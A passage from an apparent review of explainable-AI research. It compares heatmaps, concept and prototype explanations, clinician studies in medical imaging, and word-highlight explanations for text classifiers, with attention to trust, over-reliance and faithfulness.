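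Short sets can also be baffling. Two of the most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops were "fairy" and "coal". As with the odd words that LIME found in newsgroup posts, the classifier may rely on something irrelevant, or the method may have misnamed what it relies on. Canizales and colleagues raise the second possibility for one family of classifiers, whose translation to and from CLIP may have been poor. They used a language model rather than people to judge which concepts were relevant, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could predict a classifier's output from these sets.

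### Putting the name and the place together

Heatmaps and concepts each provide information the other lacks, and several newer systems combine them. *SketchXplain* (2026) starts with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts from named concepts, and draws a separate Grad-CAM map for each one. The viewer sees each concept's name, importance and location in the image. An explanation with five concepts therefore has five maps, so it provides more information but takes longer to read.

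Some evidence suggests that combining concepts with heatmaps helps. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants given concepts were right 75% of the time, and those also given heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, but the study was too small to settle the question (p = 0.09).

The extra map can also create doubt. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes concepts in words and marks where they occur. People agreed that the marked areas were right in only 61% of responses. When they agreed with both the visual pattern and the marked area, they rated the explanation useful in 89% of responses. Agreement about location and usefulness was considerably lower for the concepts ranked second to fifth than for the most important one, which is another reason to show only a few concepts.

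### Prototypes

Prototype models explain predictions with image patches instead of words. ProtoPNet, one of the two that Kim and colleagues tested, stores patches from training photographs and compares them with parts of a new one. To identify a bird, it might match the wing in the new photograph with the wing of a known species, and it adds up such similarities as evidence for each species. The other model, ProtoTree, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, with one comparison at each branch. Neither needs a fixed vocabulary, but the viewer has to work out what two patches have in common, which for a wing could be its colour, stripes or angle.

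Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions are very large. The version of ProtoPNet in the study had 1,669 prototypes for 200 species, and the tree had 511 nodes. For ProtoPNet, they showed the evidence for only one or four species and removed the similarity scores, weights and activation maps, partly because they wanted people to judge the similarity for themselves. Colin and colleagues object that this kind of simplification makes comparisons between methods unfair, because complexity is one of the things a comparison should measure. The objection is sound if the aim is to rank the methods as their inventors designed them. But people could hardly have reviewed 200 species per photograph, so testing the full version might only have confirmed that it was unusable.

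Even after the simplification, the ProtoPNet studies took people 13.6 minutes on average, about twice the 6.9 minutes for the Grad-CAM studies. One of the ProtoPNet tasks also had four photographs instead of ten.

People seemed to understand that similarity to the prototypes matters, since they gave higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of the species they chose than to those of the species they rejected. However, their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's. The p-values imply that each correlation used only about ten points, so some agreement may have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that a prototype explanation can show exactly the patches the model uses, to a viewer who knows that similarity matters, and still fail if the viewer's idea of similarity differs from the model's measure of it. Counting words or patches would not reveal this failure.

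### Trust in concepts and in predictions

Concept names can be similarly wrong, even in a model that has to predict from the concepts. A concept bottleneck model computes its final answer from concept scores with simple arithmetic that anyone can check, but the score named "red bill" may not measure red bills. During training, the model can use that score to encode any information that helps identify the species, a problem known as leakage.

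Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a score that penalises this. It combines three quantities: accuracy, which is the share of correct answers; sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image; and precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators also found in the image. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision)

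A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for false concepts. The table compares two of their models for identifying bird species from 312 attributes, such as "black wings". The first learned to detect the attributes from human labels, while the second used CLIP's estimates of how well each attribute's name fits the photograph.

| | Trained on human labels | Based on CLIP |
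|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Sparsity | 0.966 | 0.837 |
| Active concepts per photograph | about 11 | about 51 |
| Precision | 0.538 | 0.153 |
| Clarity | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The more accurate model gave a longer and mostly false description of the bird. CLIP's estimates were only slightly better than chance at detecting the attributes, so the model must have used them as signals of something other than the named attributes. The shorter explanation was also more truthful, contrary to the usual trade-off, but it came from a less accurate model that needed human labels for training.

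Panousis and Marcos then asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images each and rate whether the model had classified each image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). They call a model's average rating its trust. Across models, trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with accuracy. The last two correlations were not statistically significant.

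The p-values imply a sample of only eight models, so the small difference between Clarity and precision is weak evidence for the combined score. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation with trust. The safest reading is that people trusted models whose concepts matched the picture, and that the number of concepts made little detectable difference once the concepts were right.

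Average trust does not measure whether people trusted the right predictions. Suppose a model is correct on 80 of 100 images. If an explanation leads people to rate every prediction at 1, the average is 1. If a better explanation leads them to rate the 80 correct predictions at 1.5 and the 20 wrong ones at −1.5, they catch every mistake, but the average falls to 0.9. The first explanation scores higher on trust, although it gives people no way to spot an error. In the actual study, if trust was related to accuracy at all, it tended to be lower for the more accurate models. Panousis and Marcos suggest that low Clarity stops people from judging correctness reliably, but testing that would require separate ratings for right and wrong predictions.

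Kim and colleagues' earlier study separated correct predictions from wrong ones. People shown Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Adding three example photographs of the predicted species raised acceptance of the correct predictions to 83%, but people still accepted 63% of the wrong ones. They might have accepted as many without any heatmap, so this doesn't show that the heatmaps caused the over-reliance. For ImageNet photographs, people accepted 71% of the correct predictions and 55% of the wrong ones.

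These participants also thought they understood the methods reasonably well. Across all the heatmap and prototype studies, they rated their understanding at an average of 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. They still valued the explanations, and on average would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

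In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, letting people correct a model's concepts brought their answers closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and it could lead to over-trust.

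## Medical images: what clinicians gain and lose from more explanation

Clinicians have expert knowledge of the images they interpret, unlike most of the people who predicted classifiers' outputs from heatmaps and concepts. They also remain responsible for the diagnosis, whatever the model recommends. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of how health professionals judge and use explanations of AI systems for X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images. The table shows how many of these studies measured each outcome directly.

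| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here mostly means avoiding over-reliance. Few researchers tested it, and only a third of those who did found a benefit.

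The studies behind the table are mostly weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of them at high risk of bias and 8 at low risk. (Their three risk categories add up to 52 studies, so one count must be off by one.) Any study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically got the worst rating, and the median study had ten.

The table also mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of the AI's predictions. In a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues count the whole rise as a positive result for explanations, but the heatmap added only the last 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. They also note that when the explanations led neurosurgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

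### Why ratings and safety can diverge

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about 100 scans and is right about 80. Without explanations, doctors accept 64 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. They get 74 scans right, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. Explanations make the model more convincing, so the doctors accept 72 right answers and 14 wrong ones. They now get 78 scans right, but they also accept four more of the model's mistakes. A study with these results would show that explanations improve trust and diagnostic decisions but harm safety.

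Explanations can prevent this only if they look different when the model is wrong and doctors notice the difference, and neither is guaranteed. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gallée and colleagues in which attribute scores and prototypes made six clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions. In a 2024 eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians gave explanations no more attention when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

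The largest experiment the reviewers found on this question, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. The reviewers left the experiment out of their main count because people had designed its explanations by hand. It therefore shows how radiologists responded to explanations, but not how well a real method would perform.

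In one of the studies with a low risk of bias, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how much they had understood.

### Adding detail one step at a time

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested directly whether more detail helps. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Participants first worked alone and then with four versions of an AI system, judging ten images each time. Each version kept what the previous one showed and added something:

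1. The system named its diagnosis.
2. It added a probability for each of the three diagnoses.
3. It marked the estimated location of any tumour.
4. It distinguished areas of high and low confidence within that location.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) is a second paper by the same team. It appears to report the same experiment as the 2024 paper, since the participants, the four versions and the average trust and agreement scores for the first version all match. The 2024 paper covers trust, understandability and accuracy, and the 2025 paper adds mental demand, stress and the effect of the system's confidence. The table gives estimates from the team's statistical models. Ratings are on five-point scales, and bold marks a significant difference from the first version.

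| Measure | Paper | Diagnosis | + probabilities | + location | + confidence areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 2024 | 73.6% | 74.1% | **66.3%** | **66.8%** |
| Trust | 2024 | 3.03 | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.89 |
| Understandability | 2024 | 3.18 | 2.89 | 3.07 | **2.72** |
| Agreement with the AI | 2024 | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.26 | **3.08** |
| Change in decision time | 2024 | – | +21% | +3% | **+55%** |
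| Mental demand | 2025 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Stress | 2025 | 1.07 | 1.29 | **1.46** | 1.29 |

Clinicians were more accurate with each of the four AI versions than when working alone. More detail did not increase this gain, and the gain was smaller with the two most detailed versions. The most detailed version was also harder to understand and slower to use. Trust did not differ significantly between versions.

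The measures of load gave different results. Decision time rose most with the fourth version and stress rose most with the third, while mental demand did not change significantly. The 2025 paper nevertheless claims in its discussion that the fourth version increased mental demand, although its estimate of mental demand is slightly lower for the fourth version than for the first.

Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline. Neither paper reports that the four sets of images were equally difficult. The decline was also small, at less than one image in ten per clinician. Randomizing the order and matching the images for difficulty would have given stronger evidence that the extra detail was responsible.

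It is also unclear whether the detail made people rely on the AI too much or too little. Ud Din and colleagues count the experiment as evidence of harm to safety, but neither paper reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI suggestions. When shown the fourth version, clinicians agreed with the AI less. The system was right on 81% of images in the team's evaluation, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from rejecting correct suggestions.

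The 2025 paper argues from different evidence that people over-rely on the system. Rezaeian and colleagues compared suggestions shown without a probability with those where the system gave its diagnosis a probability of at least 90%, and with those where it gave a lower one. Low confidence reduced trust and agreement and made people slower, which would be a sensible response to an uncertain system. The abstract claims that high confidence substantially increased trust and reduced accuracy, but the increase in trust was not statistically significant.

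The accuracy figures are also odd. The paper reports a 1.5-point fall in the high-confidence group as significant and an 8.7-point fall in the low-confidence group as not significant, although the groups have similar margins of error on every other outcome. Two of the numbers may have been switched, so the finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### When the advice and the explanation can both be wrong

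*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined right and wrong AI suggestions separately. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students trained in reading chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Depending on the set, it gave no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a sentence, or both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

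Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be mostly correct even if the suggestion is wrong. For example, a sentence may accurately describe a shadow in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues therefore distinguish four situations:

| | The suggestion is wrong | The suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
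| **Less correct explanation** | It can reveal the mistake | It can make the reader doubt a right answer |
| **More correct explanation** | It can make the mistake convincing | It can support the right answer |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over all four situations. But when the suggestion was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a sentence than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The effect was strongest in the bottom-left situation, where seeing a sentence instead of no explanation made people about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion.

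When the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was poor, people were 6.6 points more accurate with a sentence than with a heatmap. They were apparently more willing to follow the AI when it gave a sentence, whatever the sentence said, which helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong.

The combination of sentence and heatmap worked best when the explanation matched the suggestion in quality, with a right suggestion paired with a more correct explanation or a wrong suggestion with a less correct one. In these cases, accuracy was about 84% with both, 79% with a heatmap alone, 77% with no explanation and 76% with a sentence alone. In mismatched cases, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9 points, though the latter drop fell just short of significance. A hospital cannot tell in advance which cases will match, so the benefit in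 practice depends on how often they do.

Participants did not notice these differences. On average, they ranked sentences first, then sentences combined with heatmaps, then no explanation, and heatmaps alone last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences. They took longer when given more explanation, from 36 seconds per image with none to 43 seconds with both sentences and heatmaps.

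The radiologists rated factual correctness, not faithfulness, so the experiment does not directly test what happens when a convincing text is unfaithful. The system's sentences could well be unfaithful, though, because the model chose a finding first and then wrote a sentence based on the image and that finding. It had also learned to write by imitating radiologists' reports, the kind of training that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

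Suppose the classifier diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital label in the corner of the X-ray, much as the earlier classifier used patient information in the background. A fluent sentence about a cloudy area in the lung would hide the classifier's reliance on the label. If the cloudy area exists, a reader who checked the sentence against the image would find the suggestion more convincing. Factual correctness therefore doesn't protect a reader from an unfaithful explanation. The results suggest that readers are especially vulnerable when the explanation is a sentence, because they accepted more suggestions with sentences even when the content was poor.

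### Deeper explanations and quicker ones

More detail can mean more information about the same output, as in the breast-cancer experiment, or a fuller account of the reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) studied the second kind. TNM staging describes a cancer's main tumour (T), spread to lymph nodes (N) and spread to other parts of the body (M). Ten radiologists staged lung cancers on scans, first alone, then with an AI recommendation, and then with an explanation.

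Each radiologist saw one case with a heatmap, one with a plot of the general concepts the AI had supposedly learned, and one with a decision tree that laid out the whole staging logic. In interviews, radiologists trusted the decision tree most because its steps resembled clinical reasoning, but they also found it more demanding. The concept plots often reduced trust because they were abstract. Six of the nine radiologists with usable rankings liked the heatmap best, even though many found it explained too little of the staging decision.

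These findings on trust and load come from interview themes, which a language model helped to code and a researcher checked, so they do not measure how much either one rose. The AI was also simulated, so the study tested the plausibility of the explanations and not their faithfulness. A consultant radiologist had prepared the recommendations and explanations from real reports, which is why the decision tree matched clinical reasoning. A tree extracted from a real neural network might match it less well, and radiologists might then trust it less or find it harder to follow.

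Baskerville and colleagues conclude that all three explanations were useful, but their statistical test compared the ratings with 1, the lowest point on a five-point scale, so even a rating of 2 counted in favour of an explanation. Only one radiologist changed a staging after seeing an explanation.

Some radiologists also criticised the explanation when it exposed faulty logic in the AI. For instance, one concept plot showed that the AI was using an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour. Exposing such flaws is a good reason to have explanations, so this negative feedback is another way in which ratings can diverge from safety.

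The radiologists wanted to choose how much explanation they got, with more for complicated cases. That seems reasonable if they can tell which cases are complicated, but the AI may still be wrong about a case that looks simple to both the doctor and the AI.

Surgeons have even less time to read during an operation. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines important structures in video of pituitary surgery. Everyone rated five additions to the same still image:

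| Addition to the outlines | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the AI is about each area | 4.18 |
| Certainty of each structure as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Percentage similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Heatmap of the areas that mattered most | 3.62 |

The two certainty displays scored significantly higher than the other three. They are quick to read and help surgeons decide whether to believe the outline, but they do not explain how the AI found it. The surgeons nevertheless gave the certainty map the highest score, 4.00, for helping them "understand how the AI works", against 3.62 for the heatmap. They may have meant that they understood when the AI was likely to be right, which is useful but is not the same as understanding how it works.

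Khan and colleagues drew the displays by hand with made-up values, and nobody used them to make a surgical decision. A certainty map from a real system would be safe to rely on only if the system were right more often in the areas it marked as certain.

### Counterfactual X-rays

A heatmap of a chest X-ray shows where to look but not what matters there. Pneumonia usually appears as a cloudy area in the lung, so its texture matters as well as its location. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) therefore made counterfactual versions of the X-rays in *GANterfactual*.

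The method trains two image generators together. One turns X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays with pneumonia, and the other does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which forces the generators to produce realistic lungs. The generators are also trained so that converting an image and then converting it back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes, such as changes to the ribs.

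The process described so far would reproduce the differences between healthy and diseased lungs in the training data, whether or not the classifier uses them. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier's prediction to the training objective, so that a generator gets a better score when the classifier gives its image the opposite prediction. If the prediction flips, the changes together are enough to flip it, but the classifier may not use all of them, since making an image realistic can require changing several things at once.

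The researchers compared these counterfactual images with heatmaps from LIME and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network. Participants who saw the counterfactuals did significantly better on tests of their mental models (their ideas of how the AI worked) and reported more trust and satisfaction.

Ud Din and colleagues call this the most rigorous evaluation in their review, because it randomly assigned 118 people to the three explanations and calculated the necessary sample size in advance. But the participants were not medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 "clinicians" and no other study contributed more. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactuals help lay people understand a classifier, and it might apply to patients. The altered image may help radiologists less, because they already know what pneumonia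 looks like, or more, because they can spot an implausible change.

### Where examples and concepts improved accuracy

Some evidence suggests that explanations other than image highlighting can make clinicians more accurate. Both of the positive safety results in the review come from Cabitza and colleagues. In their 2024 study, 16 readers saw similar past cases rather than a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In their 2025 study, ten readers saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right.

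Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. This is plausible, and would mean a longer explanation can be safer than a short one if the extra material gives clinicians a reason to disagree. The two-sided display did this by including the case against the system's answer, whereas the breast-cancer system kept adding detail about its own answer.

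The evidence is still limited. The two studies had 26 readers in total and came from the same research group, and the gain in the first was about two percentage points. Cabitza and colleagues also changed both the explanation and how the AI presented its advice. A display with arguments for both sides might help by making the doctor think again, even if neither argument faithfully describes the model.

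The best comparison between concept-based explanations and heatmaps comes from prostate MRI. In two studies by Gulum and colleagues (2022 and 2024), each with ten participants, heatmaps and similar attributions did not improve the detection of lesions, and radiologists rated them poorly, mainly for marking the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on concepts, and found better understanding, more trust and more accurate scoring of suspicious areas. The studies used different systems and designs, so the concepts may not be the only reason for the better result. A model that locates lesions well would also make its explanations look better.

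Concept explanations need not make the model less accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its predictions in terms that dermatologists use. The researchers tested their approach with eight neural networks, and performance improved in six. The system also focused on the same parts of the skin as clinicians did. The researchers treat this as a first sign that it was not relying on irrelevant marks around the lesion, though the system and clinicians could focus on the same area for different reasons.

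The study's title also mentions gains in trust and confidence. But the six clinicians in Gallée and colleagues' study became more confident even in wrong predictions when they saw attributes and prototypes. Concepts and examples do not prevent over-reliance by themselves. A hospital choosing between them and heatmaps would need to test each on cases that its own model gets wrong.

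## Text: highlighted words

Highlighted words are the text version of a heatmap, but they are easier to shorten because a program can colour only the few highest-scoring words. Because the reader already knows each highlighted word, highlights are quick to read, but several experiments found that they are also easy to misinterpret.

### From scores to highlights

The usual method scores every word and then applies a cut-off to choose which ones to highlight. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all do the scoring. For text, Integrated Gradients starts from neutral numbers in place of the words, instead of the black image it starts from when explaining images.

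The cut-off sets the complexity of the highlight, and it is often just a software default. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) studied programs that judge whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. On texts of 50 to 150 words, LIME showed the 10 most influential words, while SHAP showed a score for every word. A reader might mistake this difference in settings for a difference in how many words each method found important.

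Another approach is to train a model to select a passage. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, describe the typical design. One network reads the whole text and selects some words, and a second network sees only those words and makes the prediction. Training minimises a familiar kind of sum:

prediction error + λ × penalty on the selection

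The penalty usually favours short selections. Shen and colleagues instead let the user set the length and added a penalty for each place where the highlight starts or stops. Two separate words in the middle of a sentence have four such places, while a two-word phrase has two, so this penalty favours phrases.

The second network receives only the selected words, so they are sufficient for its prediction by construction. But the first network receives the full text, and the highlight doesn't show why that network chose those words. It could identify a negative review from the plot summary and then pass on a single negative word. Shortening this kind of highlight also changes the model. Shen and colleagues report that an earlier system was 84.0% accurate when it used less than half of each text, compared with 91.0% on the full text.

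A large language model can also quote the words it identifies as important. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl, 2024) found that how well these quotations matched human choices depended strongly on text length and task complexity. Attribution methods tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens instead. A highlighted line break may be faithful, but most readers wouldn't know how to interpret it.

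### What single words lose

Suppose a sentiment model scores "The food was not bad" at +2, where positive numbers mean a positive rating. The invented scores below show the effect of removing "not", "bad" or both, and the effect in a similar sentence with "good".

| Words kept after "The food was" | "not bad" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "not" | −1 | −1 |
| Only the adjective | −4 | +4 |
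| Both | +2 | −3 |

If the program removes one word at a time from "not bad", the score falls by 6 without "not" and by 3 without "bad", so the highlight would colour "bad" as a reason for the positive rating. Shapley values instead average each word's effect over both orders of adding the words. They are (−1 + 6)/2 = 2.5 for "not" and (−4 + 3)/2 = −0.5 for "bad", so "bad" counts against the rating.

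In the first sentence, a display that shows only the top Shapley score would highlight "not" as positive. In "not good", however, its Shapley value is (−1 − 7)/2 = −4. A reader who learned from the first sentence that "not" raises the rating would get the second one wrong.

Adding a score for the pair restores the information that separate word scores leave out. Together, the words in "not bad" add 2 − (−1) − (−4) = 7 points beyond their separate effects, so the full explanation is −1 for "not", −4 for "bad" and +7 for the pair. It is simpler to treat "not bad" as one phrase worth +2. Readers already understand the phrase as a single unit, so in this case the explanation is both shorter and more accurate than separate word scores.

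It is hard to know which words to group. A ten-word sentence has 45 pairs of words, only 9 of them neighbours, and words that belong together can be far apart. In "I wouldn't call any of it bad", four words separate the negation from the adjective. Selection models can also separate a negation from the words it modifies. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model that chose words independently picked "life affirming" without the "not" before it.

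In Sun and colleagues' comparison, phrase pairs were also the most useful format for predicting a model's outputs, though a second language model rather than people made the predictions.

### Reading the sentence into the highlight

A reader who sees only "not" highlighted in "not bad" will probably complete the phrase and assume the model treated "not" as negating "bad". But the model might just have learned that "not" is common in positive reviews, for example in "not to be missed", and the highlight could look the same. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people also filled gaps in explanations without noticing. These gaps are even harder to notice in text because people understand sentences without trying. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that readers' prior beliefs can significantly change the results of human evaluations, and that crowd workers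 are especially likely to rely on these beliefs because they earn more by working quickly.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) measured how people interpret colour highlighting. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 English review sentences and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to a sentiment model. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so if people had relied only on the colours, nothing else about the words should have affected the ratings.

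Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have larger coloured boxes. They were lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated how important the word was to them. One participant gave a full stop only a 3, despite its red colour, because they couldn't see why it would matter.

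Word length, sentence length and order had the same effects in a German fact-checking version of the experiment with 25 people. In a third experiment, 60 people saw real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. Word length again affected their ratings, but the effect of positive or negative meaning did not reappear. The evidence that people read their own opinions into highlights therefore comes from one of the two sentiment experiments and from participants' comments.

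The third experiment also tested two other displays. One showed bars above the words, which removed the effect of word length because every word had the same space for its bar. The other corrected the colours using the results of the first experiment, making them paler for words that people were likely to overrate. This correction removed the upward drift but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. Neither display corrected most of the other distortions, including people's habit of judging a word by its colour relative to others in the sentence.

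How important a word seems also depends on how its neighbours are coloured. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. A strongly coloured word could make the other word in a phrase such as "New York" seem more important, but could make a neighbour outside the phrase seem less important. The pattern differed between random colours and SHAP scores, so no single correction would remove it. Highlighting "New York" as one item would avoid the problem, and doing the same for "not bad" would also help.

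These experiments measured perceived importance, so they show that people can misread even a perfectly faithful highlight, but not how much this affects their ability to predict the model's output.

### Editing fake reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people an unusually good chance to learn how a model works. Their models separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't predict the models well just by using their own judgment of the reviews. One model was a logistic regression with a weight for each word (87.8% accuracy), and the other was BERT (89.8%).

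Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they first guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its prediction. They saw the new prediction and confidence after each edit. During training, most groups also saw highlights that updated as they typed. Edits had to preserve the guest's experience, so changing "My husband and I" to "We" was allowed, but inventing a complaint about rude staff was not. On average, each participant saw the model's output for about 225 versions of the reviews.

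Training and test reviews alternated, with two training reviews for each test review, because participants in an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal had found it hard to remember what they had learned. The table shows how often people guessed correctly across all the reviews, and the effect of their edits in the test, when they had no highlights.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Predictions changed | Fall in confidence (points) |
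|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights model, no explanation | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Word weights model, its weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights from a surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, surrogate weights and cue words | 55.7% | **31.6%** | **23.6** |

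No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which stayed slightly above the 50% expected from chance. This was true even for the word weights model, whose highlights were completely faithful. The model simply adds up the weights of all the words in a review, but a new review contains many words whose weights the participant has never seen.

Editing requires less knowledge, because someone who learns that "My" and "family" count towards "fake" can remove those words without knowing the total. While the weights of the first model were visible, people changed 36.7% of its predictions, compared with 8.2% without an explanation. Most of this advantage disappeared in the test. Arora and colleagues describe the remaining effect, a 3-point larger reduction in the model's confidence, as significant, but the confidence interval in their regression table includes zero.

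The most useful explanation for BERT came from a linear surrogate fitted to its predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The surrogate matched BERT's predictions 88.2% of the time. One group saw the surrogate's weights as highlights, along with a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. They changed significantly more of BERT's predictions and reduced its confidence more in the test, when they could no longer see the list. About one in five of their edits used a word from the list.

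This group had 40 extra words to read, which made their explanation the longest in the experiment. But they could reuse the list on every review, while a LIME highlight applies to only one. The surrogate's highlights without the list produced smaller gains that were not significant at the 5% level, so the list probably accounts for much of the benefit.

People also followed highlights that didn't help them. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, a larger share than with any other method. But editing these words lowered the model's confidence less than editing words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the surrogate.

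### Later tests of prediction

The 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues found a similar gap between how useful explanations seemed and what people could do with them. Its 36 participants all had a background in computer science. They predicted a text detector's answers before and after studying explanations of other texts. Some saw rules from a method called Anchor, such as "if the text contains 'delve', the answer is usually 'machine'".

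| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | "I understand why" (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

Only the fall with LIME was statistically significant, although participants rated LIME the most useful. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that LIME's ten-word limit may partly explain the fall. LIME was also less faithful than SHAP in one of their tests, which used texts that mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT. A good explanation should usually put its highest score in a sentence from the source the detector named, whether human or ChatGPT. SHAP did this 69% of the time and LIME 55%, about the same as random scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of LIME's short highlights from the effect of their lower faithfulness.

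So far, highlighting words in individual texts has not reliably helped people predict a model's answers to new ones. Newer work tests other formats. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict outputs from concepts, but participants could see the explanation as they answered. It showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so they may have been able to get the answer directly from it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) expresses word attributions as sentences and tests whether these, or a model's own reasons, help predict its behaviour on altered inputs.

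### Whether shorter is better

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of length by showing crowd workers only 10% to 50% of the words in 100 movie reviews. Workers guessed whether each review was positive or negative. They were right 61% of the time with the shortest selections, compared with 63% with the same number of random words. They did better with longer selections than with random words, and their accuracy levelled off once they saw about 40% of the text.

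The model had classified all of these reviews correctly, so people could match its answers just by judging the reviews. The experiment therefore shows how much text people need to recognise an opinion, rather than how much they need to understand the model. Very short selections were no better than random words. The significance test doesn't establish that they were worse, because it compared which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

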